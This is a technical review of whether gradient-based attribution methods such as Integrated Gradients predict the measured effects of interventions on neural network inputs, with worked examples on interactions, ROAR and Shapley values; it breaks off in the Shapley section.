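# Do gradient-based attributions such as Integrated Gradients match the measured effects of interventions?

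## What gradient attributions and interventions each measure

People often want to know which parts of a neural network's input a particular output depended on, such as which pixels led an image classifier to answer "dog" or which words in a prompt made one continuation more likely in a language model. Attribution methods give each part of the input a score for its share in the output. Many of them compute the scores from gradients. One of the best known is Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

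An intervention measures the effect of part of the input more directly, by changing that part, running the network again and recording how far the output moves. Like attribution, this gives one number per pixel or word, so readers of an attribution map easily mistake its scores for the results of interventions that nobody ran.

### The network as a function

The network is a function $f$ with input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. Each $x_i$ is a feature, such as the brightness of one pixel. In a language model, the features are usually the coordinates of an embedding, the vector that represents a word. A classifier may have a thousand outputs, but an attribution concerns one at a time, so $f(x)$ is a single number, such as the score for the class "dog". The same notation applies to components inside the network if the variables are activations (the numbers that its internal units produce) and $f$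 is the computation from them to the output.

The gradient of $f$ at $x$ is the list of its partial derivatives. The entry $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes as $x_i$ changes slightly and all other features stay fixed. After a forward pass computes the network's output, one backward pass applies the chain rule from output to input to compute all $n$ derivatives. Training uses the same procedure, so every deep learning framework provides it.

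Many networks contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes $\max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its derivative is 1 where $z$ is positive and 0 where $z$ is negative. The output of a network with ReLUs can therefore stay constant over one range of a feature's values and change strongly over the next.

### Three scores from gradients

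The simplest attribution score is the gradient itself. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. An image network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. The paper's saliency map is the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel (for colour images, the largest across the colour channels). Simonyan and colleagues used these maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network was trained only on class labels. This result shows that salient pixels tend to lie on or near the object, but it doesn't measure how much the class score would fall if those pixels changed.

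Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, and keeps the sign. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) described this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The score therefore estimates the effect of an intervention, using only the slope at a single point.

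*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the gradient and gradient times input rank two features differently. A person's capital in ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the next dollar should go into the second. If the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, the amounts each investment brings in, and the first ranks higher. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and gradient times input a global one, because the latter describes the effect of a feature's presence relative to a reference state.

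IG makes the reference state explicit. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image, and it averages the gradient on the way from there to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. The network receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$, the actual input at $\alpha = 1$, and a blend of the two in between. With a black baseline, the blends are copies of the photograph that brighten from black to normal. All features move at once and in proportion, along a line that the following sections call the joint path. The integral is the average of the derivative over this path, and multiplying by $x_i - x'_i$ converts this average rate into an amount. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient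 at $m$ points along the path.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and that the network scores near zero. For text, they use all-zero embeddings, though they concede that these are not a valid input to a text network.

### The score from an intervention

The intervention effect of feature $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_{i \leftarrow r_i})$$

where $x_{i \leftarrow r_i}$ is the original input with $x_i$ replaced by $r_i$ and every other feature left alone. A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the output was higher with the original value in place. (Some authors subtract in the other order, which flips the sign.) The replacement value $r_i$ may be zero, an average or a value from another input, and the choice affects what the experiment measures. For a component inside the network the procedure is the same: overwrite one activation, recompute everything downstream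 of it and compare the outputs.

Occlusion is an intervention on the input. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. On a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and a ball still in view, the network's most probable label became "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether the classifier was identifying the object or relying on its surroundings. Occlusion gives strong evidence on that question because it directly measures the change in the network's output.

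Measuring an intervention's effect doesn't require derivatives, but Ancona and colleagues showed that the effect of replacing one feature with zero can be written in the same form as IG, as the feature's value times its average derivative. The average is taken over inputs in which only that feature changes, from zero to its actual value, whereas IG averages over a path on which the other features change too.

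### A network with one input

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the trouble with plain gradients on a tiny network with a single input and a single ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

When $x$ is below 1, the number inside the ReLU is positive and $f(x) = x$. Above 1, the ReLU outputs zero and $f(x)$ stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output goes from 0 to 1.

At $x = 2$ the graph is flat, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0. By either score, the feature contributed nothing, even though it is the only feature.

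IG averages the derivative along the path from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. An intervention that resets the input to 0 also has an effect of $f(2) - f(0) = 1$.

This failure led Sundararajan and colleagues to their first axiom, sensitivity, which requires a feature to receive a non-zero score if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Gradients violate this axiom wherever the function has levelled off at the input. Shrikumar and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that a ReLU that is not firing can still carry information, even though its gradient is zero.

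IG satisfies sensitivity because it satisfies a stronger property, completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

The IG scores add up to the whole change in output between baseline and input. By the chain rule, the output changes with $\alpha$ at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, with the derivatives taken at the current point on the line. Integrating this rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change in output, and integrating the $i$-th term of the sum gives the IG score of feature $i$.

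A computed sum can miss this target because a computer evaluates the gradient at finitely many points. With five equally spaced points in the example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), two of the gradients are 1 and three are 0, so the computed IG is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. The completeness residual, the computed sum minus the required sum of 1, is −0.2. For smooth functions, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the size of the residual equals the error of the numerical integral over all features together. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking the residual and adding points if it is too large.

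Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. A method that divided $f(x) - f(x')$ equally among all features, whatever the network, would satisfy it. In the one-variable example, the sum has a single term, so IG had to match the intervention. With two or more features, the scores must sum to the effect of changing all the features together. A single intervention changes only one feature, and where features interact, the individual effects need not add up to that total.

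The remaining axiom, implementation invariance, requires identical scores for any two networks that produce the same output on every input, even if their internal workings differ.

### What each score costs

Interventions measure influence directly, but people use gradients mostly because they take less computation. Every intervention needs its own forward pass, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje noted in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), so the number of passes grows with the number of features. Ancona and colleagues mention a perturbation method that could take hours for one image. A gradient needs one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of features. IG needs both passes for each point on its path, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

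A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, a ratio that *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) uses to estimate computation. One gradient therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes, and IG with 300 points about as much as 900. Occluding each pixel of a 100 by 100 image separately takes 10,000 forward passes. But a model with 20 input features needs only 20 interventions, which take less computation than IG with 20 points. For small models, saving computation is no reason to use gradients, and one can measure the effects of interventions directly. Dhawan did so in *FlyHack* (2026), with a model of the fly's visual system that has 604 classes of connection.

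The number of points varies a good deal in practice:

| Where | Points on the path |
|---|---|
| Image, text and chemistry models, typical range (Sundararajan and colleagues) | 20 to 300 |
| Translation model (Sundararajan and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000 |
| Default in Captum, a software library for attribution | 50 |

Recent work on language models has tended to need more points than the typical range of 2017. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) found that the error settled at around 500 points for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, and used 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026) reports 512 points for most baselines and 2,048 for a few difficult ones. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), an interactive tool for models of the Earth system, defaults to four points for speed, and completeness still varied considerably at that setting in its tests. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*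 page, the source of the default of 50 above, also describes an option to return the residual along with the scores.

In large language models, the difference in computation limits which methods are feasible. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) notes that measuring the effects of $N$ components takes $N$ separate interventions per prompt, whereas attribution patching estimates all $N$ effects from gradients with one backward pass. It adds that these estimates can be far off. IG is practical at this scale only along the joint path, where one set of gradients serves every component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) considers a version that moves one attention head at a time (a head is a unit that carries information between positions in the text). With ten points per head, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would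 need 10,240 backward passes per prompt. A single task would take roughly 25 days on one graphics processor, which Zhang and Wang judged infeasible. They report that researchers usually screen all components with a fast approximation and intervene only on a short list. An influential component that the approximation scores near zero is therefore never measured.

### Why the case for IG rested on axioms

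The 2017 paper does not compare IG with interventions, and Sundararajan and colleagues explain why. They considered a test from earlier work that randomly varies the intensities of the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the output drops. If the attribution is good, the drop should be large. But the altered images could look unnatural, and the output might drop only because the training data contained nothing like them. They also considered checking whether the scores fall inside boxes that people had drawn around the object. But a network may legitimately use the background, and in one of their pictures, of a cabbage butterfly, IG also highlighted pixels on the leaf. No test they could think of could separate the effects of altering the data from faults in the model or in the attribution method.

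"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" instead starts from the properties any attribution should have and identifies the methods that have them. This problem has the same mathematical form as one in economics, dividing the cost of a project among its participants. A theorem from economics shows that only methods that integrate gradients along some path always satisfy four conditions. Two of these are completeness and implementation invariance. The third is that a feature scores zero if the network's output does not depend on it, and the fourth is that the scores of a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores. Among methods that use a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable features alike.

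The worry about empirical tests is serious if the aim is to find out whether an attribution is right in general, but less so if we only want to know whether the scores predict what this network will output when a stated feature takes a stated value. A misbehaving model does not undermine this narrower test, because the scores should predict its misbehaviour too. Unnatural inputs are still a problem because they affect whether the intervention was worth predicting, but the measured effect is exact for the change that was made. IG partly shares this problem, since half-darkened photographs and half-zeroed embeddings may also be unlike anything in the training data.

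The axioms guarantee that the attribution score matches the intervention's effect for a feature that the network ignores, since both are zero. For a feature that the network uses, the axioms alone don't settle whether the two match. Sensitivity requires a non-zero score only when no other feature differs from the baseline, and completeness constrains only the sum of the scores.

A more recent standard defines faithfulness in terms of interventions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful, for a given family of interventions and a given tolerance, if its scores predict the observed effects within that tolerance and training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. The paper also argues that gradients measure sensitivity to infinitesimal changes, whereas people usually care about removing a feature or changing it substantially. Integrated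 Gradients averages gradients over a substantial change, which should help, but it changes all the features at once. The remaining question is whether its scores, which take little compute, predict the measured effects in a real network with thousands of features.

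## What makes an intervention a ground truth

Checking attribution scores against measured effects requires knowing exactly what was measured. In a typical experiment, described in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), a language model reads "The manager" and has to choose between "is" and "are". The experimenter also runs the model on "The managers" and saves the activation of one component. They then run the model on "The manager" again, replacing that component's activation with the saved one, and record how far the model's preference shifts towards "are".

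Five choices define this experiment:

- the function and its input (the model, reading "The manager")
- the component (one attention head, say)
- the replacement value (the head's activation on "The managers")
- the output measure (the score for "are" minus the score for "is")
- the treatment of everything else (whatever does not depend on the component keeps its value, and the computer recalculates whatever does).

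The resulting number is an interventional ground truth. Once the five choices are fixed, anyone who has the network can run it twice, subtract, and get the same number up to rounding. The number is exact only for those choices, and changing any of them can change it.

The replacement value is the choice people most often leave unstated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes no sense until one specifies what the input should be instead.

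The choice of output measure can even reverse the sign of a feature's effect. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose there are only two classes, both with a logit of 0, and a feature adds 1 to the first logit and 2 to the second. The feature raises the first class's logit by 1 but lowers its probability from 50% to 27%. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) call such a feature a weak positive contributor in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*.

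The measured effect of an intervention depends on whether everything else is held fixed or allowed to change. Mueller retells an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. If we remove the boulder and let events unfold, the hiker never ducks and still survives, so the boulder had no effect on survival. If we send the boulder but hold the hiker upright, the hiker dies. Similarly, freezing the activations downstream of a component measures a different effect from recomputing them.

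### Causes inside the computer

The measurement can be exact because the causal system is small. Janzing and colleagues treat the numbers fed into an algorithm as the causes of its output, and distinguish these numbers from the real-world properties they describe. Their simplest example is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, with two binary features that are always equal in the data, so anyone who observes $x_2$ can predict the output perfectly. Averaging over the two orders of learning the features gives $x_2$ a score of ¼ when both equal 1, because learning $x_2$ first raises the expected output from ½ to 1 and learning it second adds nothing. But setting $x_2$ by hand never changes the output, so its intervention effect is zero.

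Both numbers are correct, but only the zero describes $f$. *Null importance* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms by defining a feature as causally null if no setting of it changes the distribution of the response, regardless of its statistical association with the response. The distinction also mattered in an experiment on loan applications in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), where changing applicants' features according to interventional scores lowered the predicted risk of default far more than changing them according to scores based on observed correlations. Neither result shows that the applicants would have repaid their loans, because intervening on a model's input gives evidence about the model, not about what happens to a borrower whose income rises.

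*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods can be described by how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise each feature's influence. Two methods can therefore run identical interventions but report different scores because they summarise the results differently. For this reason, the ground truth in this report is the individual measured effect, not a summary of many effects.

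### Boxes and planted features

Researchers have also judged attributions by other standards, such as the "pointing game", which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) discuss in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*. An attribution passes if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. But a network may use pixels outside the box, as the butterfly picture in the previous section illustrated.

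In a second approach, researchers add a marker to each training image that reveals its label, train a network on the marked images and check whether attributions highlight the marker. Li and colleagues showed how much the results depend on the choice of marker. They made two marked versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, one with square number stamps and the other with stripes that encode the class in binary. They wrote one attribution method that exploited the square shape and another that exploited the stripes. Each scored above 0.9 on the dataset it was built for and 0.6 or less on the other. In a separate test based on removing pixels, the method for squares beat three standard methods on the stamped images and came last on ordinary CIFAR-100.

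Planting a marker also tells us what a network had reason to learn, and we still need an intervention to find out what it computes. (Hand-built networks, whose designers know the rule, don't have this problem.)

### Retraining after removal

The best-known test of this kind is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018). For every training and test image, ROAR replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Accuracy should fall further when the attribution is better.

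Hooker and colleagues retrained because removing pixels without retraining looked uninformative. When they replaced a random 90% of pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on such images reached 63.53%, so the images still held most of the information needed for the task. Surprisingly, removing pixels by their plain gradient or IG scores lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random, on three datasets and at every fraction from 10% to 90%.

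ROAR does not measure an intervention effect as defined above, because retraining replaces the function, so this result is weaker evidence against IG than it appears. The new network has different weights and may rely on pixels that the old one did not use. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the two models differ and that accuracy may hold up when the remaining pixels duplicate information in the removed ones.

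Cai and colleagues traced much of the bad result to what they call the Sign issue. ROAR removes pixels from the highest score downwards, so it leaves pixels with large negative scores in place. A negative score often marks a feature that two classes share and that points more strongly to the other class. Suppose that stripes appear in images of classes A and B, and that the network treats them as evidence for B. ROAR deletes the stripes from images of B, where they score high, but leaves them in images of A, where they score negative. Stripes, previously a weak clue, now occur only in images of A, so the retrained network can identify the class from them alone.

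Cai and colleagues therefore reversed the procedure by keeping the highest-scoring pixels, removing the rest and retraining. High accuracy is now the good result. The extended version of their paper (2025) gives the accuracies when 90% of pixels are gone:

| Dataset and test | Random | Gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, highest removed (lower is better) | 78.6% | 88.9% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, highest kept (higher is better) | 78.6% | 94.4% | 99.0% |
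| CIFAR-10, highest removed | 63.3% | 74.1% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, highest kept | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.9% |
| STL-10, highest removed | 60.2% | 62.2% | 60.7% |
| STL-10, highest kept | 60.2% | 60.4% | 72.0% |

IG does worse than random selection in every removal test and better in every reversed test. The explanation also fits a result in the original ROAR paper, where squaring the scores, which discards their signs, raised gradients and IG slightly above random. However, IG was barely above random on SwinT, an ImageNet model, in a version of the reversed test that saves compute by retraining only the last layer.

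ROAR also gives better scores to attributions that mark solid patches. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of deleting 90% of each picture in a set of bird photographs, neither of which uses any information about the network. Accuracy after retraining was 62% with scattered random pixels deleted and 5% with one random rectangle deleted. Blurring an attribution map, which cannot add information about the network, improved its ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Most of these maps had squared scores, so the sign issue can't explain the improvement.

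Both ROAR and the reversed test measure how useful the remaining pixels are to a retrained network. IG's poor result in ROAR is therefore weak evidence that it fails to predict intervention effects, and its success in the reversed test is weak evidence that it does predict them.

### Removal, insertion and groups

With the function held fixed, there are still several interventions to choose from. Removal starts from the actual input and replaces one feature, which gives the effect $\Delta_i$ of the previous section. Insertion starts from the baseline $x'$ and puts in one actual value:

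$$\Delta_i^{\text{ins}} = f(x'_{i \leftarrow x_i}) - f(x')$$

Group removal replaces a set $S$ of features at once:

$$\Delta_S = f(x) - f(x_{S \leftarrow r_S})$$

If $S$ contains every feature and the replacement values are those of the baseline, $\Delta_S$ equals $f(x) - f(x')$. By completeness, the IG scores sum to the same difference, so their total always matches the measured effect of this intervention, apart from numerical error.

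A function with two inputs shows how far the other interventions can diverge:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

Replacing $x$ with $x_1 + x_2$ in the one-input network of the previous section gives $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network of the same kind. For the input (1, 1), with zero as both baseline and replacement value, the output is 1. Removing $x_1$ leaves it at $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, and so does removing $x_2$. Removing both lowers the output to 0. Starting from (0, 0), inserting either feature alone raises the output to 1.

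IG's joint path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Each partial derivative is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches ½ and 0 afterwards, so it averages ½ along the path, and each feature's score is ½.

| Quantity | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insertion effect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IG | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Effect of removing both together | | | 1 |

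There is a good case that the true influence of $x_1$ is zero. Someone who wants to know whether deleting $x_1$ would change the output needs this answer. It also follows from an account of causation that Mueller traces through David Hume and David Lewis, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. But then neither feature counts as a cause, although together they account for the entire output. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Mueller warns that experiments that change one component at a time will systematically miss such causes.

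The argument for 1 is that $x_1$ is sufficient by itself. Someone looking for every feature that can produce the output would want to include both, and would accept that their effects add up to twice the actual change.

The argument for giving each feature ½ is that the scores add up to the actual change in output and interchangeable features get equal scores. ½ is also the average of the removal and insertion effects, which is what $x_1$ would add on average if the two features were added in random order. But none of the interventions in the table changes the output by ½, so the IG score does not predict the effect of deletion.

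I don't think learning more about the function could settle the matter. The advocates of all three answers agree that the output is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at the other three corners, but they disagree about what "influence" should mean. Anyone who claims that IG is right or wrong here therefore has to say which intervention they are comparing it with.

### Inputs the network has never seen

The main objection to treating interventions as ground truth concerns the altered inputs. It can be set out as an argument:

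1. Replacing a feature usually produces an input unlike anything in the training data.
2. On such inputs, the output depends on accidents of training as well as on what the network learned from data.
3. So the measured effect does not show how much the feature matters to the network.

The first premise is usually true, as with the grey squares and all-zero embeddings of the previous section. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports the same problem for components inside the network, where a wide range of interventions push activations away from their natural distribution, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. But the premise depends on the replacement value, since swapping "manager" for "managers" gives an ordinary input.

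*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an example that supports the second premise. Suppose someone trains a language model to judge the sentiment of single words, and measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol. Every altered input is then the same mask, which never appeared in that training. The model's output on the mask depends largely on its starting weights and training settings, yet that output is used to calculate every importance score. The collapse in accuracy that Hooker and colleagues saw without retraining also supports the premise, since the altered images still held most of the information.

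The objection succeeds if a feature "matters" only when the network learned from data to treat it as evidence, as the sentiment example shows, but not if "matters" means that this replacement changes this network's output by this amount. Hase and colleagues make this point themselves, although they go on to argue against unfamiliar inputs. For a single trained model, they write, there is "no ambiguity" about why its confidence fell: someone replaced the features. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training.

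An artificial dataset from the ROAR paper shows how easy it is to confuse the two readings. Four of its 16 features carry a weak signal about the label, plus noise that all 16 share. The other twelve carry only noise. Hooker and colleagues removed the twelve first and found that, without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. They took this as a failure of the test, since those features hold no information about the label. But a linear model fitted to such data generally gives the twelve some weight, because it can use them to subtract the shared noise from the other four. The test without retraining was therefore right that the fitted model depends on the twelve features, even though ROAR was also right that they hold no information about the label.

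The objection still applies to whether an effect is worth predicting. If users think an importance score describes what the model learned, an effect that would change with the random seed will mislead them.

One remedy is to train the model on altered inputs. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy of every text with between 50% and 95% of its tokens replaced at random, keeping the original label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets and made the models much more robust to token removal. Unlike ROAR, this procedure tests the same network it explains. But the network has to be trained this way from the start, so the procedure can't help explain an existing model.

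### Agreement and validity

These two concerns correspond to the two conditions in the definition of faithfulness from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the previous section introduced. Agreement means that the measured change in the output logit, $\Delta\ell$, lies within the tolerance $\xi$ of the change $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ that the scores imply before anyone runs the intervention:

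$$|\Delta\ell - \widehat{\Delta\ell}| \le \xi$$

An intervention is valid if training prepared the model for the change. To test masked words, the model must have been trained on masked text. Edits to internal variables must stay within the range of values those variables normally take. The paper's model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in masked words, so masking meets this requirement.

Either condition can hold without the other. In a linear model, gradient times the change in a feature exactly predicts the effect of every replacement, including absurd ones that training never covered, so agreement is perfect even where the intervention is invalid. A model trained on masked text may respond sensibly to a mask even though its gradients predict that response badly. Validity is also a matter of degree, because a model trained on text with random words masked may not have encountered the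 pattern produced by masking the highest-scoring words in each sentence.

Checking agreement requires only access to the network, but checking validity requires knowing how it was trained. Even when the interventions are clearly valid, agreement depends on which family of them is chosen. Suppose a network computes $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and its training data included many zeros. If the family consists of the two single removals, IG predicts an effect of ½ for each, but the measured effect is 0, so IG is unfaithful at any tolerance below ½. If the family consists of removing both features together, the IG scores sum to 1, which equals the measured effect.

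## Why interactions separate Integrated Gradients from single interventions

In the previous section, IG and removal disagreed on $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, which has a kink where its two features sum to 1. The disagreement doesn't depend on the kink, because the smooth function $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ has the same values at the four corners of the unit square and gives the same three results. The table compares it with two other smooth functions, all with the input (1, 1) and with zero as both baseline and replacement value.

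| Function | Output | IG, each feature | Removal, each feature | Insertion, each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 |

For the product $x_1x_2$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$. Along the joint path $(\alpha, \alpha)$, this derivative rises from 0 to 1, so it averages ½. For $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, the derivative is $1 - x_2$, which falls from 1 to 0 and also averages ½. An IG score of ½ and an output change from 0 to 1 therefore don't determine whether removing the feature would eliminate all of the output, half of it or none.

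The three functions differ in how their features interact. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes an interaction as how much one variable's influence on the output depends on another variable, and distinguishes this from correlation between the two in the data. In $x_1x_2$, each feature has no effect without the other, while in $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, each makes the other redundant. The average has no interaction, and all three numbers agree there.

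### Moving one feature at a time

When only one feature changes along the path, IG reproduces the effect of an intervention exactly. If the baseline equals the input except at feature $i$, where it has the replacement value $r_i$, then the IG score of feature $i$ equals the removal effect $\Delta_i$.

To prove this, let $g(t) = f(x_{i \leftarrow t})$ be the output as a function of feature $i$ alone. Its derivative $g'(t)$ is the partial derivative of $f$ at $x_{i \leftarrow t}$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

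$$\Delta_i = g(x_i) - g(r_i) = \int_{r_i}^{x_i} g'(t)\,dt$$

and substituting $t = r_i + \alpha(x_i - r_i)$ gives

$$\Delta_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x_{i \leftarrow r_i + \alpha(x_i - r_i)}\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The right-hand side is the IG formula for this baseline. All other features score zero because their values don't change along the path. Setting $r_i = 0$ gives the formula for occlusion from Ancona and colleagues. For $x_1x_2$, the path that changes only $x_1$ runs through the points $(\alpha, 1)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1 at every such point, so $x_1$ scores 1, which equals the effect of removing it.

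Two forward passes give the same number as the integral, so the theorem is no reason to compute it. The theorem is useful because it isolates why IG and the measured effect disagree. If the intervention replaces a feature with its baseline value, exact IG can differ from the effect only because the other features change too.

### The gap as a difference of gradients

Take an ordinary baseline $x'$ and let the intervention replace feature $i$ with $x'_i$. Subtracting the second integral from the IG formula gives the gap:

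$$\mathrm{IG}_i - \Delta_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr) - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x_{i \leftarrow x'_i + \alpha(x_i - x'_i)}\bigr)\right]d\alpha$$

At each $\alpha$, feature $i$ has the same value at both points in the brackets. The other features are partway between their baseline and original values at the first point, and at their original values at the second.

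The gap is zero for additive functions, $f(x) = c + h_1(x_1) + \dots + h_n(x_n)$. The derivative with respect to $x_i$ is then $h_i'(x_i)$, which doesn't depend on the other features, so the bracketed term is always zero. Nonlinearity alone therefore does not cause disagreement. For example, IG matches the effect of removing either feature alone from $x_1^3 + e^{x_2}$.

If $f$ has continuous second derivatives, we can also bound the gap. Let $M_{ij}$ be the largest absolute value of $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i \partial x_j$ in the box between baseline and input. At a given $\alpha$, feature $j$ differs between the two points by $(1-\alpha)(x_j - x'_j)$, and $1 - \alpha$ averages ½, so

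$$|\mathrm{IG}_i - \Delta_i| \le \tfrac12\,|x_i - x'_i| \sum_{j \ne i} M_{ij}\,|x_j - x'_j|$$

For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the bound is ½, which equals the actual gap. In an image of 10,000 pixels, the sum has 9,999 terms, so weak interactions can add up to a large gap. Interactions can also cancel. For $x_1x_2 - x_1x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), the IG score and the removal effect of $x_1$ are both zero, although $x_1$ interacts with both other features. So agreement on one input doesn't prove that a network lacks interactions.

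### Products of many features

The gap widens as more features take part in the same interaction. For the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_k$, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, the derivative with respect to each feature is $\alpha^{k-1}$ at the point on the path where all features equal $\alpha$. Its average over the path is $1/k$, so IG attributes $1/k$ to each feature. Setting any one feature to zero changes the output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. With ten features, IG therefore attributes to each feature a tenth of its measured effect.

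IG can also rank features in the wrong order. For example, adding a separate term to the product of ten gives $f = x_1x_2\cdots x_{10} + \tfrac12 x_{11}$. IG assigns 0.1 to each of the first ten features and 0.5 to the last. But removing any one of the first ten lowers the output by 1, while removing the last lowers it by only 0.5. Someone using IG to find the most damaging single deletion would therefore choose $x_{11}$, whose removal has the smallest effect.

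Sums of such products are multilinear functions, which *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) uses to speed up the computation of attributions. Each term has a coefficient $c_T$ and multiplies together the features in some set $T$, each to the first power:

$$f(x) = \sum_T c_T \prod_{j \in T} x_j$$

With a baseline of zero, the calculation for a single product applies to every term:

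$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{1}{|T|}\, c_T \prod_{j \in T} x_j \qquad\qquad \Delta_i = \sum_{T \ni i} c_T \prod_{j \in T} x_j$$

IG divides each interaction equally among its inputs, whereas removal counts the full interaction for every input in it. Insertion counts only the terms that contain $x_i$ alone, because every other term still includes an input set to zero.

### The Shapley value

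The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages an intervention's effect over the possible contexts. We start from the baseline, switch features to their actual values one at a time in random order, and record how much the output changes when we switch feature $i$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average of this change over all orders. If $i$ goes first, the change is its insertion effect, and if it goes last, its removal effect. Each step changes one feature, so by the theorem above, integrating the gradient along the step would give the measured change exactly.

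*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls path methods such as IG the continuous analogue of this procedure. For multilinear functions with a zero baseline, the two give the same scores. A product term is zero until its last member is added, and each of its $|T|$ members is equally likely to be added last, so each gets $1/|T|$ of the term.

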